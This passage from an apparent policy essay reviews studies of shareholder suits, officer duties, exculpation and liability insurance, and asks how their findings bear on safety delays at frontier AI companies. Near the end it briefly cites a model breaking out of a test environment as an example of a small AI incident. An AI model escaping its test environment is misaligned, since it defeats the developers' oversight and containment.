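Toynbee and three colleagues gathered derivative suits against American public companies from 1996 to 2015 and found no significant change in the number of suits after a state passed a universal demand law (Toynbee 2021, *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks*). Derivative suits were rare in those states both before and after. If the laws did not make suits less likely, it is hard to see how they could have changed companies' behavior by reducing fear of suits.

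Lin and colleagues had found a drop of about a fifth. But they used roughly 500 suits filed between 2000 and 2013, when only five states passed universal demand laws. Toynbee and her colleagues conclude that differences between states probably reflect trends that had already begun.

The laws' history also gives some reason for doubt. States usually passed them as part of a general revision of corporate law, and legislators and lawyers seem to have paid them little attention. A shareholder could also still argue in court that the board had been wrong to refuse.

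Managers might still have believed they were safer and behaved differently. Toynbee and her colleagues therefore looked for changes in accounting, disclosure, executive pay and governance. They found some, but the results disappeared after small adjustments to the statistical model, and several of the changes had started before the laws. They did not test recalls, injuries or patents, so the findings on those outcomes may still hold, but they need a better explanation than a fall in lawsuits.

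Another problem is that more than 20 papers have used these same laws to study different outcomes. If the laws had no effect and researchers ran 20 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 64%. Researchers have probably run many more tests than they published.

#### Opposite results on pollution

Two studies of carbon emissions reached opposite results, which shows that universal demand laws can be an unreliable test of how liability affects companies. Ahmed and Mertzanis (2025), in *Litigation pressure and pollution*, studied S&P 500 companies from 1993 to 2020 and estimated that emissions were 48% higher after a universal demand law. Treepongkaruna, Boonlert-U-Thai and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder litigation and carbon emissions*, estimated that the laws reduced emissions by 19%.

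Both results are plausible. Managers who fear suits less may stop spending money on cleaner equipment, or they may feel free to spend it without justifying the cost to shareholders. Less fear of suits could likewise make a board more or less willing to delay an AI model. One likely reason the results conflict is that few companies published emissions figures before the early 2000s, by which time most of the 23 states had already passed their laws. Both estimates may therefore depend heavily on a few states.

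Findings on broader measures of corporate conduct also conflict. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Freund, Nguyen and Phan, 2023) found that weaker litigation rights lowered companies' social responsibility scores. *Shareholder litigation rights and ESG controversies* reports that public controversies over companies' environmental, social and governance conduct fell by about 41% after the laws, and suggests that protected managers prefer "a quiet life". By contrast, *Shareholder Protection and the Cost of Capital* (Houston, Lin and Xie, 2018) found that companies took more risks.

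### A ruling on officers and workplace injuries

In *Gantler v. Stephens* (2009), the Delaware Supreme Court stated explicitly for the first time that officers owe the same duties as directors. *Executive Fiduciary Duties and Workplace Safety* (Shen, Yerramilli and Zou, 2021) studies the effects of this ruling and so avoids the problems with universal demand laws. It uses government injury records from 2006 to 2011 to compare workplaces owned by Delaware companies with similar workplaces owned by companies incorporated elsewhere.

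After the ruling, injuries at the Delaware companies fell by 0.64 a year for every 100 full-time workers relative to the comparison group, or about 8% of the average rate. Injuries severe enough to keep someone off work or change their duties fell by about 11%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the ruling.

The improvement was larger in companies where none of the executives responsible for risk sat on the board. That makes sense if liability was the cause, because executives who were also directors already owed these duties. The improvement was also larger where those executives were well paid relative to the chief executive and where the company already had a system for managing risk, but smaller in companies short of money.

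The ruling came during the financial crisis, which could have affected Delaware companies differently. Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how profits, share returns or employment changed. They also got the same result from a separate safety rating when they left out 2008 to 2010. No check can change the fact that the thousands of workplaces provide evidence about only one court ruling in one state.

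This study is probably the most relevant to AI releases, because executives make most release decisions and exculpation does not protect them in derivative suits. It suggests that liability works best on people who are close to the danger and have the staff and authority to reduce it. A head of safety with a small team and no power to delay a launch might worry more about being sued but be able to do little to reduce the danger.

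Shen and colleagues also cite research showing that chief financial officers who were not directors disclosed bad news earlier after *Gantler*. If safety executives responded the same way, boards would hear about failed tests sooner.

### What share prices show about exculpation

Researchers have mostly studied exculpation through event studies, which measure how share prices moved when a court or legislature changed the law, after adjusting for the rest of the market. Bhagat and Romano, who have reviewed the method, describe it as well accepted in finance. It shows whether investors expected to gain from the change, but not why. A share price could rise because investors expect managers to build better products or to sell dangerous ones at a profit. Harm to outsiders affects the price only if the company is likely to pay for it.

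Grinstein and Rossi (2014), in *Good Monitoring, Bad Monitoring*, examined the ruling against Trans Union's directors. Over three days, shares in slow-growing Delaware companies returned about 1% more than shares in similar companies elsewhere, while shares in fast-growing ones returned about 1% less. Investors apparently thought stricter courts would discipline managers of mature businesses but make managers of growing ones too timid.

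When Delaware allowed exculpation the next year, share prices reacted only weakly. *The Elimination Of Director Liability And Stockholder Returns* (Janjigian and Bolster, 1990) found that Delaware companies' shares did somewhat worse than others' while the legislature considered the law, but the difference was not strong. *Shareholder Wealth Effects of Directors' Liability Limitation Provisions* (Brook and Rao, 1994) found no significant reaction overall among companies that adopted exculpation clauses, but a rise among those performing badly, which may find it hardest to attract directors without such protection.

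These small reactions do not prove that exculpation left boards' behavior unchanged. Investors may have expected the law before the legislature debated it, and directors had rarely paid damages anyway.

Companies have also been slow to protect their officers from liability. Delaware allowed officer exculpation in 2022. In *Sticky Charters?*, Frankenreiter and Talley (2026) used AI and older methods of text analysis to examine charters more than three years later, and found that far fewer companies had adopted it than most observers had predicted. If fear of liability had been keeping executives from pursuing valuable projects, their boards would probably have adopted it quickly. But adoption requires a shareholder vote and the clause does not cover derivative suits, so many boards may have thought it wasn't worth the trouble.

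Delaware's 2025 amendments also had no obvious cost to investors. *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025) compares large companies in and outside Delaware but does not control for other differences between them. It also notes that the biggest companies may be the least likely to suffer from misconduct, so the effect could differ at smaller ones.

#### Companies that choose Nevada

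Nevada protects directors and officers from liability more than Delaware does, so companies incorporated in Nevada might take more risks. Michal Barzuza and David Smith found in 2014 that Nevada companies were 30% to 40% more likely than others to publish financial results that they later had to correct.

However, companies choose where to incorporate. Executives who are inclined to be careless with the accounts have a reason to choose Nevada, and would probably be careless in Delaware too. Barzuza and Smith thought this choice explained much of the difference, though they found some evidence that the law itself also made companies' accounts worse. In 2018 Ofer Eldar took a more favorable view of Nevada, finding that its law might even raise the value of some small companies whose insiders own many of the shares.

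The same problem would affect any comparison between SpaceX and Anthropic. If SpaceX released riskier models, the reason might be Texas law or Elon Musk himself, who preferred Texas law in the first place.

### Does insurance make managers reckless?

Directors who know that an insurer will pay have less reason to avoid a lawsuit, a problem economists call moral hazard. Much of the research uses Canadian companies because they have disclosed their directors' and officers' insurance, which American companies are not required to do.

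In a 2011 study of Canadian companies, Chen Lin, Micah Officer and Hong Zou found that those with directors' and officers' liability insurance were more likely to make acquisitions that destroyed value, according to a summary by Lin and colleagues. Later research found that insured companies also paid more to borrow, which suggests that lenders saw heavily insured managers as a risk.

Those patterns could arise even if insurance did not affect anyone's decisions. Managers know more about their plans than outsiders do, and those who expect trouble have a reason to buy more cover. The invented figures in the table show how this could mislead a researcher.

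| | 100 reckless companies | 100 careful companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average insurance cover | $300 million | $100 million |
| Disasters in a year, with this cover | 10 | 2 |
| Disasters in a year, if nobody had cover | 10 | 2 |

Canceling all the insurance policies would prevent none of the disasters, but a researcher who saw only the first two rows would find that companies with three times the cover had five times as many disasters.

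There is some evidence that managers buy more insurance when they expect to be sued. John Chalmers, Larry Dann and Jarrad Harford looked at 72 American companies that had just listed their shares. Those that bought more cover when they listed had worse share returns over the next three years. The managers may have known that investors were paying too much and expected a lawsuit when the price fell.

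The bias can also run the other way. A very cautious board may buy a lot of insurance and avoid risky projects, which would make insurance look safer than it is. Researchers try to separate these explanations statistically, but they need changes in a company's insurance that don't reflect its plans, and such changes are rare.

An unwise acquisition is also a poor proxy for a dangerous release. It mainly costs shareholders money, and an executive may want it because running a larger company brings more pay and status. The insurance research gives some reason to worry that well-insured directors are less careful, but it does not show how much less careful they would be about a model that could kill people. Interviews with underwriters in the mid-2000s suggest that insurers do little to make directors more careful.

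### How boards respond to a court ruling

None of the studies above measures how boards changed after *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Blue Bell oversight case, and none includes the board of a frontier AI company. *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (2019) describes how boards responded to another Delaware ruling, *Investors Bancorp* (2017), which made it easier for shareholders to challenge the pay directors give themselves. The researchers matched Delaware companies with others of similar size in the same industry and region.

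Delaware companies' share prices fell when the court announced the decision, mainly at companies with high research spending and volatile shares. The companies then added independent members to the board committees that set pay. These results suggest that boards notice rulings that affect their members personally, and that investors in research-heavy companies dislike such rulings.

Changing a committee is one of the easiest ways for a board to respond. By analogy, an AI company might react to a tougher oversight ruling by adding an independent director to its safety committee, which would help in court. The study's results on pay cannot show whether that director would ever delay a model.

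### How well the findings apply to AI companies

The recall study found the largest effect where institutional investors did little monitoring. If that pattern holds more widely, shareholder suits should matter most at companies such as Meta and SpaceX, where one man has a majority of the votes and investment funds cannot outvote him. Those suits are hardest to bring at SpaceX, because Texas law now restricts them far more than a universal demand law does. SpaceX may therefore respond more strongly to the restrictions than the companies in the older studies did.

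But a controlling founder can also protect a company from other kinds of pressure. The Alabama dissertation found that workplace accidents rose at companies targeted by activist hedge funds, which buy shares and press for higher profits. These companies spent less on safety and put more strain on their workers. A hedge fund could put pressure on Microsoft, but it could not outvote Mark Zuckerberg at Meta or Elon Musk at SpaceX.

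Averages are a poor guide to frontier AI companies because there are so few of them. An estimate from thousands of companies can be correct even if many of them did not respond to liability at all, and six companies with unusual boards and famous founders may not behave like the average.

A similar study of AI companies would also be very difficult to run. If six companies each planned four major releases a year, and their boards or managers normally delayed a quarter of them for safety reasons, there would be six delays a year. If weaker liability reduced delays by 30%, there would be about four, and researchers couldn't reliably tell that drop from chance. They would need many years of data, during which both the models and the law would change.

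The harms are different too. The workplaces in the *Gantler* study had about eight injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers, so a manager could change a procedure and soon see whether it worked. A company might release dangerous models for years without a catastrophe and conclude that its safeguards were good. The studies of recalls and injuries also mostly concern accidents that a company could pay for, but it might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

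Smaller AI incidents, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, are more comparable to the injuries in the study than catastrophes are. They happen often enough for executives to learn from them, and a legal duty could encourage executives to report them. The study therefore gives more support for expecting fewer of these incidents than for expecting fewer catastrophes.

Close competition does not necessarily make companies less careful. In the Alabama dissertation, competition from imports reduced workplace accidents, including severe ones, and this may be because companies under pressure are less able to withstand the disruption an accident causes. In AI, however, the safety measure is often a delay, and a rival can take customers while a company waits.

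A lawsuit against one company can also affect its rivals. In *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 87 prominent environmental suits filed between 2002 and 2020 against companies among the top five in their industries. Other companies in the same line of business cut their releases of toxic chemicals by 16.9% compared with companies in related businesses. If a suit made several AI developers more careful at once, each would lose less business by delaying a release. But the companies in the study had to report their chemical releases to the government, so plaintiffs and researchers could check whether they had improved. AI companies report some incidents to regulators, but there is no comparable public measure of how dangerous their models are.
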